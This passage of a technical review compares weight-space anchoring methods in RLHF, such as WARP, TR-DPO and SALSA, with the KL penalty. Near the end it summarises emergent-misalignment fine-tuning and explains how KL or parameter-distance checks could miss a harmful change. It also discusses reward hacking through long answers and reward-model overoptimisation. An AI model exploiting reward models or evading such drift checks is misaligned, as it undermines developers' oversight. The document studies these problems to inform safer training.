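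The experimental results match the direction in every column. Spherical merging of two policies gave a higher reward than either policy at slightly higher KL, and the reward was highest with equal weights and after the full 9,000 steps. Plain averaging lowered the KL and changed the reward less than spherical merging did. When Ramé and colleagues merged up to five policies, adding policies lowered the KL under plain averaging and raised the reward under spherical merging.

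The formula covers only two models, so for larger M, WARP merges the models one at a time, which the paper calls "certainly suboptimal". With five perpendicular task vectors, the first two get coefficients of 0.54 each and the last gets 0.31. This lowers the gain only slightly, from 2.24G with equal coefficients to 2.19G. The results also varied little across five repetitions.

Merging can help only because each run falls short of the best reward possible at its KL. Yang and colleagues proved that the best policy under a given KL limit is unique, so two runs that both reached the frontier at the same KL would be nearly the same policy, and merging them would return that policy. The gain from merging measures how much of each run's drift did not raise reward. A better-optimised single run might recover some of that gain. Ramé and colleagues tried averaging the checkpoints of one run after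 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000 steps before interpolating, which takes less compute than training several runs, but it brought no improvement. Checkpoints from the same run share most of their accumulated errors, so averaging cannot cancel them.

Ren and colleagues provide independent evidence that models trained with reinforcement learning merge well. Their GRPO models lost less performance when merged than supervised models did, and the same was true with PPO and REINFORCE++ and on base models of up to 24 billion weights. However, Ren and colleagues merged models that had learned different tasks, and did not measure KL.

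A rule proposed in earlier supervised work on merging fine-tuned classifiers fails here. It interpolates towards the initial weights with η = 2cos Ω/(1 + cos Ω), which is 0.67 at 60° and zero at 90°, so at 90° it would discard everything the runs had learned. The rule treats whatever two runs do not share as noise, but in a model with 7 billion weights, the shared part can be a minute fraction of the length of δ and still account for the gain in reward.

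### Interpolating back and starting again

Ramé and colleagues interpolated the merged model towards its starting weights at η = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Merging more policies raised the whole curve of reward against KL. Longer training improved reward at low KL as well as at high KL, as long as η was smaller afterwards. Moving along a fixed frontier would not have improved reward at low KL, so the longer runs must have improved the direction of δ, not only increased its length.

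WARP also tests interpolation on a single policy, without a merge. The gain in reward was much smaller than with two merged policies. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining independent runs, and interpolation towards the initial model mainly sets the position on the resulting curve. This is evidence against the idea that moving back towards θ0 is valuable in itself.

Choosing η is also harder than a reward–KL plot suggests, because interpolation affects different abilities differently. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested interpolated versions of Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma 3. At η = 0.3, the model followed explicit instructions poorly, scoring 39 on the IFEval test. The score reached 78 at η = 0.9, with a jump from 63 to 78 between 0.7 and 0.8. From η = 0.3 to 0.9, accuracy on a hard reasoning benchmark rose only from 66.1% to 67.4%, while calibration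 error on the same benchmark, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, more than tripled.

WARP then starts another round of training from the model at η = 0.3, which is useful because it combines low drift with some of the reward already gained. Under the quadratic law, this model would have 9% of the merged model's KL. The nearly linear KL curve on Gemma 7B suggests a figure closer to 30%.

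The WARP experiments had five rounds with two policies in each. The runs lasted 9,000 steps in the first round, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two. Each round gave a better frontier than the last, by a shrinking margin. Starting the second round from η = 0.5 gave better results at high KL, while starting from η = 0.3 was better at KL below 65. The paper recommends the smaller step for developers who can run more rounds. Merging all four policies, two from each start, did better than merging either pair, but required training twice as many policies.

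The procedure resembles Elastic Reset, but Elastic Reset restarts its average from θ0 each time, which bounds the distance from the initial model. Each round of WARP interpolates towards the model at the start of that round, so the starting point keeps moving. If every round moved the model one unit in the same direction before interpolation, the successive starting points would be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 units from θ0, and the distance would keep growing without limit. Interpolating towards θ0 instead would give distances of 0.3, 0.39 and 0.42, approaching 0.43.

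Ramé and colleagues compared the two targets and found similar frontiers. They kept the moving target because the same η then works in every round and the model advances steadily into regions of higher KL. They liken this to DiLoCo, a method for training one model on distant computers, in which each computer takes many steps by itself and a central step then applies a fraction of the combined change. In that analogy η is a learning rate, so there is no reason to expect the model to stay near its start, and its distance from the initial model depends on how many rounds a developer runs.

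### Preference scores and benchmarks

Apart from reward-model scores, the evidence comes from two comparisons. In one, Ramé and colleagues had models answer the same held-out prompts and scored each pair of answers. A much better answer scored 1.5, a better one 1, a slightly better one 0.5 and a tie 0, with negative values for worse answers. The table gives the average scores against three open models from Mistral.

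| Model | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mistral 7B v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Moving anchor only | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

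A single run with a moving anchor only matched Gemma 1.1, Google's released version. Merging and interpolation raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.07 in the first round, and further rounds brought the lead over the single run to about 0.1 against each opponent, equivalent to one answer in five going from a tie to slightly better. The scores stopped rising after the third round, although the reward kept improving a little, so the last two rounds probably fitted the model to the reward model more than they improved its answers.

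This is the better of the two comparisons because it includes a run with the moving anchor alone, which differs from WARP only in the merging, the interpolation and the extra rounds. However, it doesn't control for computation. Counting both policies, WARP took 46,000 training steps in its first three rounds and 66,000 in all five, while the single run took 9,000.

The other comparison sets the third-round model beside Gemma 1.1 on standard benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt.

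| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Primary-school maths | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH | Competition maths | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across school and university subjects | 56.4 | 57.6 |

The 11-point gain on GSM8K is large, but it cannot be attributed to merging, because nothing shows that Gemma 1.1 was trained with the same initial model, prompts, reward model or number of steps as WARP. Any of these could change a maths score by several points. To isolate the effect of merging, the table would need a row for a single run with the same set-up. It would also need a row for the initial model to measure the alignment tax, since a model can beat Gemma 1.1 on every benchmark and still have lost ability since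 supervised fine-tuning.

WARP is intended partly to protect what the model learned in pretraining. Yet scores on MMLU, the test that depends most on that knowledge, rose by only 1.2 points, while scores on reasoning tests rose by much more. A model that had learned to write longer and more careful solutions would show the same pattern, and there is direct evidence that WARP's answers grew longer.

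### Length, variety and the single reward model

Reward models often prefer long answers. Ramé and colleagues found that answer length grew with KL, and grew faster in later rounds, so that the third-round model wrote longer answers than the first-round model at the same KL. Some of the improvement in the frontier from round to round may therefore come from better exploiting this preference, and KL does not detect such exploitation.

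As a remedy they subtracted 0.0005 from the reward for each token of the answer. This penalty is sizeable, since 320 extra tokens would lower the reward by as much as the gap between the two fixed-anchor plateaus. One run trained with it gave much shorter answers, which shortened as training went on. They then merged this policy with one trained without the length penalty. The merged model wrote shorter answers than an ordinary merge and had a better frontier, which they attribute to the two runs being more different. This agrees with the earlier argument that merging helps most when the errors of the merged models are unrelated.

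Merging cannot cancel errors that all the runs share, and runs trained against the same reward model share its errors. If the reward model overrates long answers, every task vector includes a push towards length, and the merged vector preserves it. The reward axis of the frontier cannot reveal this problem, because the same reward model scored the results. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that its scores reflect human preferences accurately only at low KL. They could not check the results with a larger reward model, because they had already used the largest available one for training.

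Variety declined too. Pairs of answers to the same prompt were compared using BLEURT, a learned metric of text similarity. Their similarity rose closely with KL, both during training and along the interpolation path. Interpolating back towards the initial model therefore restores variety, but only by reducing drift overall. On this evidence, WARP gets more reward for a given loss of variety but does not change how much variety is lost at a given KL.

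The remaining limit is computation. Each round needs several reinforcement-learning runs, which Ramé and colleagues call "a feature rather than a bug" because it lets developers turn more computing power into better post-training. The runs within a round can proceed in parallel on separate machines, and the finished model is a single network, so using it takes no extra compute. A laboratory may well find this acceptable, but a comparison of methods should give the KL-penalised baseline the same total compute as WARP, for example by choosing the baseline from a search over β with five times as many steps.

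### Other moving and averaged anchors

Direct preference optimisation has an anchor as well. For each prompt it takes a preferred answer y<sub>w</sub> and a rejected one y<sub>l</sub> and minimises

−log σ(βm), where m = log[π(y<sub>w</sub>)/π(y<sub>l</sub>)] − log[π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>w</sub>)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y<sub>l</sub>)]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), π<sub>ref</sub> is normally the initial model, and m is how much more strongly the policy favours the preferred answer than the reference does. The size of a pair's gradient with respect to m is proportional to σ(−βm), which starts at 0.5 and approaches zero as m grows. At β = 0.05 and m = 60, it is about 0.05.

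*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski et al., 2024) proposed updating the reference during training. Its method, TR-DPO, either mixes a fraction α of the current weights into the reference at every step (the soft update) or replaces the reference with the current model every τ steps (the hard update). Both updates move m back towards zero and restore the push towards full strength.

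They argue that this prevents a common failure of DPO, in which the probability of the preferred answer falls along with that of the rejected one, and the lost probability goes to texts the preference data doesn't cover. Once the gradient has become small, training can hardly reverse this shift. In a toy problem, DPO shifted probability to unseen sequences, and both versions of TR-DPO reduced the shift.

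The soft update worked best on the smallest model tested with α = 0.5 to 0.6. Each step therefore replaced half or more of the reference, and after five steps the initial model made up only 1% to 3% of it. WARP's average gives the current weights a share of only 1% at each step. With the soft update, the reference is almost the same as the current policy, so it constrains the policy very little, and training keeps pushing on every preference pair until someone stops it.

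Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on dialogue and summarisation, using DPO and two related losses. For each setting, GPT-4 compared 500 answers with those of a model trained with a fixed reference. The hard update won more comparisons than it lost in 15 of 18 settings, and the soft update did so in 10. The gains quoted in the introduction (8.4 points for DPO and about 15 for the other two losses) are the hard update's results for the middle-sized model on summarisation, where it did best. On the same model and task, the soft update lost to plain DPO, 40.0% to 47.8%.

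When training started from the pretrained Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with the soft update and 27.7% with the hard one. When it started from Meta's chat model, the gains were about 3 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figures from another group's paper and copied its set-up, so small differences in training could explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain 9 points.

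Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against KL from the original supervised model for several values of β, with GPT-4 grading answers to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL the fixed and updated references gave similar quality. As KL grew, quality fell sooner with the fixed reference, and the updated reference reached a higher peak. Plotting quality against variety gave the same pattern. The WARP experiment also found an advantage only further from the initial model, but this was a different setting and the judge took no part in training. In theory, updating the reference K times at the optimum amounts to dividing β by K, but they conclude that lowering β is not enough to get the same effect. The advantage must then come from how the optimisation proceeds, which fits their explanation about the fading push.

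Standard tools now support this idea. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents TR-DPO as the answer to a "stale" reference and shows how to run it in TRL, a widely used open-source training library.

In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) moved the anchor once, before training. They fine-tuned two supervised models on the same data with different random seeds and averaged their weights to make a "model soup". They then ran PPO from one of the two models, with the KL penalty measured against the soup. Before any reinforcement learning, the average reward on the line between the two models was highest at the midpoint, which is the soup. With three models, it rose towards the centre of the triangle they form and fell outside it. A penalty that pulls the policy towards the soup therefore pulls it towards higher reward, at least at first.

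GPT-4 Turbo preferred the resulting models to ordinary PPO models in all nine combinations of three models and three test sets, but only narrowly, with win rates from 50.7% to 57.2%. The largest win rate came from MT-Bench, where 80 two-turn questions give 160 comparisons and a standard error of about 4 points. Ordinary PPO often did no better than the supervised model on two of the test sets, so it was a weak baseline. A PPO run that starts from the soup and also uses it as the anchor would show whether the new anchor matters or the soup is just a better initial model.

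Developers also average policies when they prepare models for release. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes merging three checkpoints from different phases of one preference-training run for Bielik, a Polish language model. Ramé and colleagues found no improvement from this kind of average, but Bielik's developers used a different training method and wanted to combine different styles of response. They also merged supervised models before preference training, as a soup does, and tried adding the original base model to the three checkpoints. If the four models had equal weights, that last merge would interpolate the averaged policy towards the base model at η = 0.75.

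## Whether distance in weights tracks distance in behaviour

Resets, merging and interpolation all change the distance between two sets of weights, but developers care about the distance between two behaviours. Interpolation relies only on drift falling as one model moves back along its own path towards θ0. Penalising the size of δ, or using it to compare training runs, also requires that a model with a shorter δ has drifted less than a different model with a longer one. There is much better evidence for the first assumption than for the second.

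### Moving back along one path

If the logits are linear in the weights, KL cannot rise as a model moves back towards θ0. Let g be the log-ratio log(π/π0) between the fine-tuned and the initial model for a given answer. The interpolated model is then approximately π0 · exp(ηg), rescaled, and differentiating its KL divergence gives

d KL(π<sub>η</sub>‖π0) / dη = η · Var<sub>η</sub>(g)

where the variance is over the interpolated model's own answers. A variance is never negative, so KL can only grow or stay level as η grows. This agrees with the quadratic law near η = 0, where the variance is roughly constant, and with the straighter curve after heavy fine-tuning, where the variance shrinks.

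The almost linear KL curve on Gemma 7B is consistent with this, and Ramé and colleagues got the same shape however many policies they merged. They comment that since interpolation brings the weights closer, "it is natural that it would also bring the resulting policies closer". However, their proof uses linear logits and the convexity of KL, not the length of δ, so it covers points on the line between two models but not two models that are merely equally far from θ0.

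Under the same assumption, the logarithm of perplexity on human text is a convex function of η, so an interpolated model's log perplexity is never higher than the straight line between the values at its endpoints. The film example from the first section shows how much the two measures can differ. Model G had nearly stopped writing "dull", and model S had started writing "sublime".

| | Model G | Model S |
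|---|---|---|
| KL to the initial model, η = 1 | 0.68 | 2.76 |
| KL to the initial model, η = 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Perplexity on human text, η = 1 | 31.7 | 4.0 |
| Perplexity on human text, η = 0.5 | 5.8 | 2.1 |

Both models' KL falls as their weights move back toward the initial weights, as the theory requires. But moving both back by the same fraction of their parameter distance reversed their order, with model G having a quarter of model S's KL at η = 1 and seven times as much at η = 0.5. As η increases, model G's KL rises steeply and then flattens, whereas the curve on Gemma is convex. This suggests that losses of variety as extreme as model G's did not dominate Gemma's drift.

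Abilities change less predictably than KL under interpolation. Earlier sections described a 15-point jump in Gemma 3's instruction-following between η = 0.7 and 0.8, and a LLaMA-3-8B mixture whose benchmark average was below those of the two models it was made from. A developer can count on an interpolated model's probabilities being closer to π0's, but still needs to test each ability at the chosen η.

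### Why equal distances can hide unequal drift

For a small change δ in the weights, the KL is about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher matrix, so it depends on the direction of δ as well as its length. If F has the value 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, a small step along the first produces about 10,000 times the KL of an equally long step along the second.

| Step from θ0 | Parameter distance | KL |
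|---|---|---|
| Along the sensitive direction | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Along the insensitive direction | 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| Along the insensitive direction | 5 | 0.125 |

The first two models are equally far from θ0, but their KLs differ by a factor of 10,000. The third is 50 times as far from θ0 as the first, but its KL is only a quarter as large. A step in the insensitive direction would need a length of 10 to match the first model's KL.

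Some weight changes have no effect on the output. A simple hidden unit might compute b · max(0, a·x), where a and b are weights and x is its input. With a = 2 and b = 3, it returns 6x for positive inputs. With a = 6 and b = 1, it returns the same outputs, although the weights have moved a Euclidean distance of about 4.5. Keeping a = 2 and raising b from 3 to 3.1 moves the weights by only 0.1 but changes every non-zero output by about 3%.

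The Fisher matrix also depends on the prompts. Moving the weights in one direction may change answers to programming questions but leave poems almost unchanged. The behavioural distance between two models therefore varies with the set of prompts, and no single measure of parameter distance can track it across all of them.

In a large model, most directions are probably insensitive. If 1,000 directions out of 8 billion had the same nonzero Fisher value and the rest had zero, a random step would be spread over all of them, and its expected KL would be one eight-millionth of that of an equally long step along a sensitive direction. Ren and colleagues compared two steps of equal length in Llama-3.1-8B. Starting from a model trained on one task, they moved the weights towards a merge with a model trained on another task, and separately in a random direction. The random step had minimal effect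 on performance. The step towards the merge clearly damaged models trained by supervised fine-tuning, but not those trained by reinforcement learning.

Random changes are not always harmless. Lan and colleagues nearly destroyed Qwen3's ability to write by deleting a random half of δ and doubling the rest, which introduced an error as long as δ itself. This change may have done more damage because it was larger. Ren and colleagues got a δ of length 6.5 from supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. If a typical weight has a size of about 0.01, the whole weight vector of an 8-billion-weight model has a length of about 900, so that δ is about 0.7% of it. Lan and colleagues' two models differed by 3.8% to 7.9%. Under the quadratic law, a step ten times as long has about a hundred times the KL. The error in Lan and colleagues' experiment was also largest in the weights that fine-tuning had changed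 most, which are probably more sensitive than average.

Within one experimental set-up, parameter distance may vary too little to rank policies. Ramé and colleagues found that their separately trained policies had task vectors of nearly equal length in each of Gemma's 28 layers. The spherical merge had a task vector of the same length, but its reward and KL were both higher.

### Function distance during ordinary training

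Before anyone applied the question to RLHF, *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) compared the two distances as a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Distance in weights was Euclidean. To measure distance in behaviour, the researchers gave two networks the same inputs, averaged the squared difference between their output probabilities over those inputs, and took the square root. A few hundred examples were enough to estimate this function distance to within a few per cent.

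The answer depended on which points they compared:

- Between successive passes through the data, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of training, so the passes that moved the weights more tended to change the outputs less.
- Between successive updates, they were correlated late in training and less so at the start, when the network learned fastest.
- Measured from the initial weights, they had a clean positive relationship, but its form changed as training went on.

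Early in training, a given change in the weights altered the outputs more than it did later. The ratio of function distance to parameter distance fell, then levelled off at about the time the test error stopped improving, though the network was still changing. Removing weight decay (which shrinks the weights) and batch normalisation (which rescales values inside the network) changed some of the trends, but the ratio still varied during training.

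Of the three relationships, the one between behaviour and distance from the initial weights is the relevant one for drift, and it is also the most encouraging. But it comes from a single training run of one network that started from random weights, and such a network moves much further than a language model does in fine-tuning. Like the earlier evidence, it covers only the weights along a training path.

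Between separate runs, however, large distances in weights accompanied small differences in behaviour. Benjamin and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 images from three random initialisations. The weights started far apart and moved further apart, but the functions started out nearly the same and changed in almost the same way for the first part of training. Language models fine-tuned from one θ0 start with the same weights, so the example exaggerates the problem for RLHF.

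They also tested which distance makes the better anchor. A network learned eight versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and they measured how much of the first version it retained. One method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty on weight changes:

(λ/2) Σ<sub>i</sub> F<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>A,i</sub>)²

Here θ<sub>A</sub> holds the weights after the earlier task, F<sub>i</sub> is the Fisher value of weight i, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty follows the quadratic law for KL but ignores interactions between weights. The alternative penalised changes in the network's outputs on 1,024 stored examples. This output penalty retained more of the earlier learning than elastic weight consolidation did, but less than synaptic intelligence, another weight penalty, which gives more protection to the weights that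 contributed most to earlier learning. So a weight penalty can do as well as an output penalty if it measures each weight's importance well. None of the methods in the earlier sections measures the importance of each weight. Resets and interpolation move every weight back by the same fraction, and Heterogeneous Model Averaging distinguishes only between a few blocks of layers.

### Weight change as a predictor of forgetting

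Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the most direct comparison for fine-tuning in *RL's Razor*. Besides testing the link between KL and forgetting that Lambert describes, they tested whether weight changes predict forgetting, using a small network that they could train to convergence many times.

In one experiment, researchers pretrained a three-layer network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to say whether a digit was even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different output distributions solved the task perfectly. Supervised runs imitated one arbitrary correct distribution, while reinforcement-learning runs received a reward for correct parity. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing images, and fitted a quadratic curve to predict it from each candidate measure. R² is the share of variation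 in forgetting that the curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π0‖π) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π0) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Weight change, squares weighted by Fisher values | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (the largest stretch of any input) | 0.58 |
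| Change in internal activations, absolute or squared | 0.52–0.55 |

The weight measures explain 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL measures explain 93% to 96%. Shenfeld and colleagues saw large weight changes without forgetting, and forgetting after small ones. The table does not include the Euclidean length of δ, the usual measure of parameter distance. It would probably do no better than the Fisher-weighted measure because, like the sum of absolute values, it ignores how sensitive the model is to each weight.

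The weak result for the Fisher-weighted measure is surprising, because it used Fisher values computed on inputs from the old task and so, by the quadratic law, should approximate the KL on that task. But the law holds only for small changes, and these networks trained until they had solved a new task, so their weights may have moved too far. Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix may also have contributed. Researchers often do this because the full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, and all four Fisher entries are 100. Raising one weight by 0.01 and lowering the other by 0.01 leaves the output unchanged, so the KL is zero. Raising both by 0.01 gives a KL of 0.02. The diagonal alone gives 0.01 in both cases.

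A further experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues supports a causal role for KL in forgetting. They found the perfectly accurate labelling closest in KL to the pretrained network and trained a supervised model on it. This model forgot less than the reinforcement-learning models. Supervised training on two arbitrary labellings gave different trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting, but forgetting plotted against KL fell on the same curve for both.

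The result is weaker for language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, by supervised learning and by GRPO without a KL penalty, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, and they attribute the rest to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. The table of competing measures covers only the small network, so it is uncertain how well parameter distance would predict forgetting in the language models.

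### Disagreement about KL as a predictor

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning, but they found a much looser link between forgetting and KL. They trained two small instruction-tuned models on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For supervised fine-tuning, they used correct answers from either the initial model or a much larger Llama model. Each cell below gives the average drop in score on the other tasks, in percentage points, then KL(π0‖π) on the new task.

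| Model and new task | Own answers | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

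GRPO has the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row, which fits the claim of Shenfeld and colleagues. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six rows. Across all 18 results, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

Part of this weakness comes from pooling the tasks. KL is far larger on Countdown than on the other two, perhaps because the answers are longer and the divergence adds up over tokens. Taking the logarithm of KL raises the correlation from 0.52 to 0.62. Each estimate also rests on only 100 examples. Even so, a KL of 3.0 went with a loss of 14 points for Qwen on MMLU, while a KL of 34.9 went with a loss of 0.9 points on Countdown, so a developer could not safely use one KL threshold for both tasks.

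Chen and colleagues did not test weight measures, so their results do not favour parameter distance over KL. The results do show that there is no reliable measure of behaviour for parameter distance to track. KL on the new task separates very different training methods but ranks similar ones poorly. KL on the old tasks would be closer to what a developer wants to know, but as Shenfeld and colleagues point out, a language model has too many old tasks to list.

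### Small, sparse and narrow updates

Reinforcement learning moves the weights less than supervised fine-tuning. For mathematics, the lengths already given were 6.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 after reinforcement learning, and Ren and colleagues found 2.36 for supervised fine-tuning on the initial model's own answers. Chen and colleagues compared similar methods and also found that reinforcement learning caused the least forgetting, so parameter distance is consistent with the largest contrast. The order of the two supervised methods is less clear. If the lengths followed the same order in Chen and colleagues' experiments, imitating the larger model moved the weights further than imitating the initial model, yet it caused less forgetting in three of the six rows.

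Mukherjee and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a network's weights, while supervised fine-tuning changes most of them. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues reported that 21% to 25% of weights moved by more than 10⁻⁵ after reinforcement learning, compared with 74% to 80% after supervised fine-tuning.

That difference may reflect only the difference in length. When a δ of length 0.78 is spread over 8 billion weights, a typical weight changes by 8.7 × 10⁻⁶, just under the threshold of 10⁻⁵. If the changes followed a bell curve of that width, 25% of them would exceed the threshold, which is the share Ren and colleagues measured for mathematics, so a small subnetwork isn't needed to explain their result.

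Shenfeld and colleagues traced the sparsity in their runs to the number format. Language-model training often uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so any change of less than 0.00003 rounds back to the old value. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which Ramé and colleagues used on Gemma, the optimiser moves a weight by roughly 10⁻⁶ at each step. A weight of 0.01 kept only in bfloat16 would therefore never change, however many steps pushed it in the same direction. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in the more precise float32 format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. The number of changed weights therefore depended on rounding and did not affect behaviour.

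Narrow training data can change behaviour far outside the task. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and tested them on the chat requests of AlpacaEval. Supervised learning reduced Llama's win rate against GPT-4 from 41.6% to 0.0% and Qwen's from 36.5% to 0.4%. After reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, the win rates were 42.0% and 34.6% respectively.

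Emergent misalignment is a more worrying case because the model stays fluent. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on a set the researchers selected. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with a single rank-one adapter, which changes one weight matrix along only one direction.

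These experiments are counterexamples to the idea that a narrow change has a narrow effect. They are weaker evidence about parameter distance, because rank is the number of independent directions in a change, and even a rank-one change can be long. Finding a counterexample for distance would require comparing the length of a harmful δ with that of a harmless one. If the harmful δ were no greater in length than an ordinary fine-tuning update, parameter distance would not reveal the harm.

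KL could miss it too. Suppose that the initial model gives a harmful answer to some question with probability 0.001 and the fine-tuned model does so with probability 0.2. The smallest KL consistent with this change is

0.2 · log(0.2/0.001) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.999) ≈ 0.88

The KL limit of 200 at which Ramé and colleagues stopped their runs would easily allow a rise of this kind, and so would a limit of 1. KL also depends on the prompts used to measure it. If developers used only coding prompts, they would detect the model learning to write insecure code but miss changes in its other answers. Interpolating back towards θ0 should reduce the harmful answers, since it reduces any change that the path introduced, but the size of the reduction depends on the same sensitivity, which the length of δ does not measure.

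### Distance from human text

All of these measurements are of distance from a reference model, not from human writing. Ramé and colleagues measured KL from the supervised model. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured KL from the instruction-tuned models they started with, which were already finished assistants. Benjamin and colleagues compared networks with earlier versions of themselves. A method that returned a model fully to θ0 would score zero on all of these measures, although the initial model already writes differently from people.

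A model can move away from θ0 and closer to how people write. Suppose that people describe a film as "good" half the time and "dull" half the time, and that the initial model writes "good" 70% of the time. If reinforcement learning lowers this to 40%, the model has drifted from θ0 but is closer to people. With linear logits, the mixture that matches people exactly is at η = 0.68. If reinforcement learning instead raises the figure to 90%, the match is at η = −0.63, beyond θ0, so even a full return to the initial model would not reach it.

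Noukhovitch and colleagues measured perplexity on human text, but only for finished models, not as a function of η or of the length of δ. An experiment to fill this gap would start with a pretrained model, the supervised model made from it and the model after reinforcement learning, then interpolate and extrapolate along the line through the last two. At each η it would record the parameter distance, the KL from π0 and the average −log p on human text that none of the models had trained on. Perplexity detects lost variety better than it detects strange new text, so the experiment should also measure how easily a classifier can tell the model's own writing from that of people answering the same prompts.

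Measuring perplexity needs no training, only one pass over the text for each value of η. If the logits are close to linear in η, log-perplexity has a single minimum along the line. That minimum lies at θ0 only if the average log-ratio of the fine-tuned model's probabilities to the initial model's is the same on human text as on the initial model's own text. If the minimum lies elsewhere, another model on the line is a better anchor for human-like writing than the one from which reinforcement learning started.

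## How weight-space anchoring compares with the KL penalty

Anchoring the weights is worthwhile only if it does something a penalty on the outputs doesn't, so the comparison depends on how well the KL penalty works. The penalty's main purpose in RLHF is to limit reward hacking. The training reward can't show whether it succeeds, because a policy that exploits the reward model's errors also gets a high training reward.

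### The penalty as early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion weights against a proxy and scored the result separately with the gold model.

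The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose and then fell. With x = √KL, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R = x(A − B log x)

where A and B depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at x = e<sup>A/B − 1</sup>, and any further optimisation makes the answers worse by the gold standard.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one at various strengths, the gold score at a given KL did not change. The penalty only made training settle at a lower KL, an effect they describe as "akin to early stopping". It did raise the proxy score at a given KL, so a plot of training reward against drift would have shown an improvement that was absent from the gold score. They warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters, and they tested the penalty with only one size of policy and reward model.

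*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward model. It fitted the formula to their results, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score, and the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much KL the preference data can justify. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. If the data contain M comparisons, a fraction p of answers suits any given prompt, and the policy's KL from the initial model is at most K, then

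gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

With p = 0.01 and 30,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 6.4, so increasing the KL beyond 6.4 does not raise the ceiling above 3.6σ. With ten times as many comparisons, the ceiling is still only 4.2σ. The bound holds for any policy that learns about the gold rewards only through the comparisons, so it applies equally to resets, merges, interpolation and a KL penalty.

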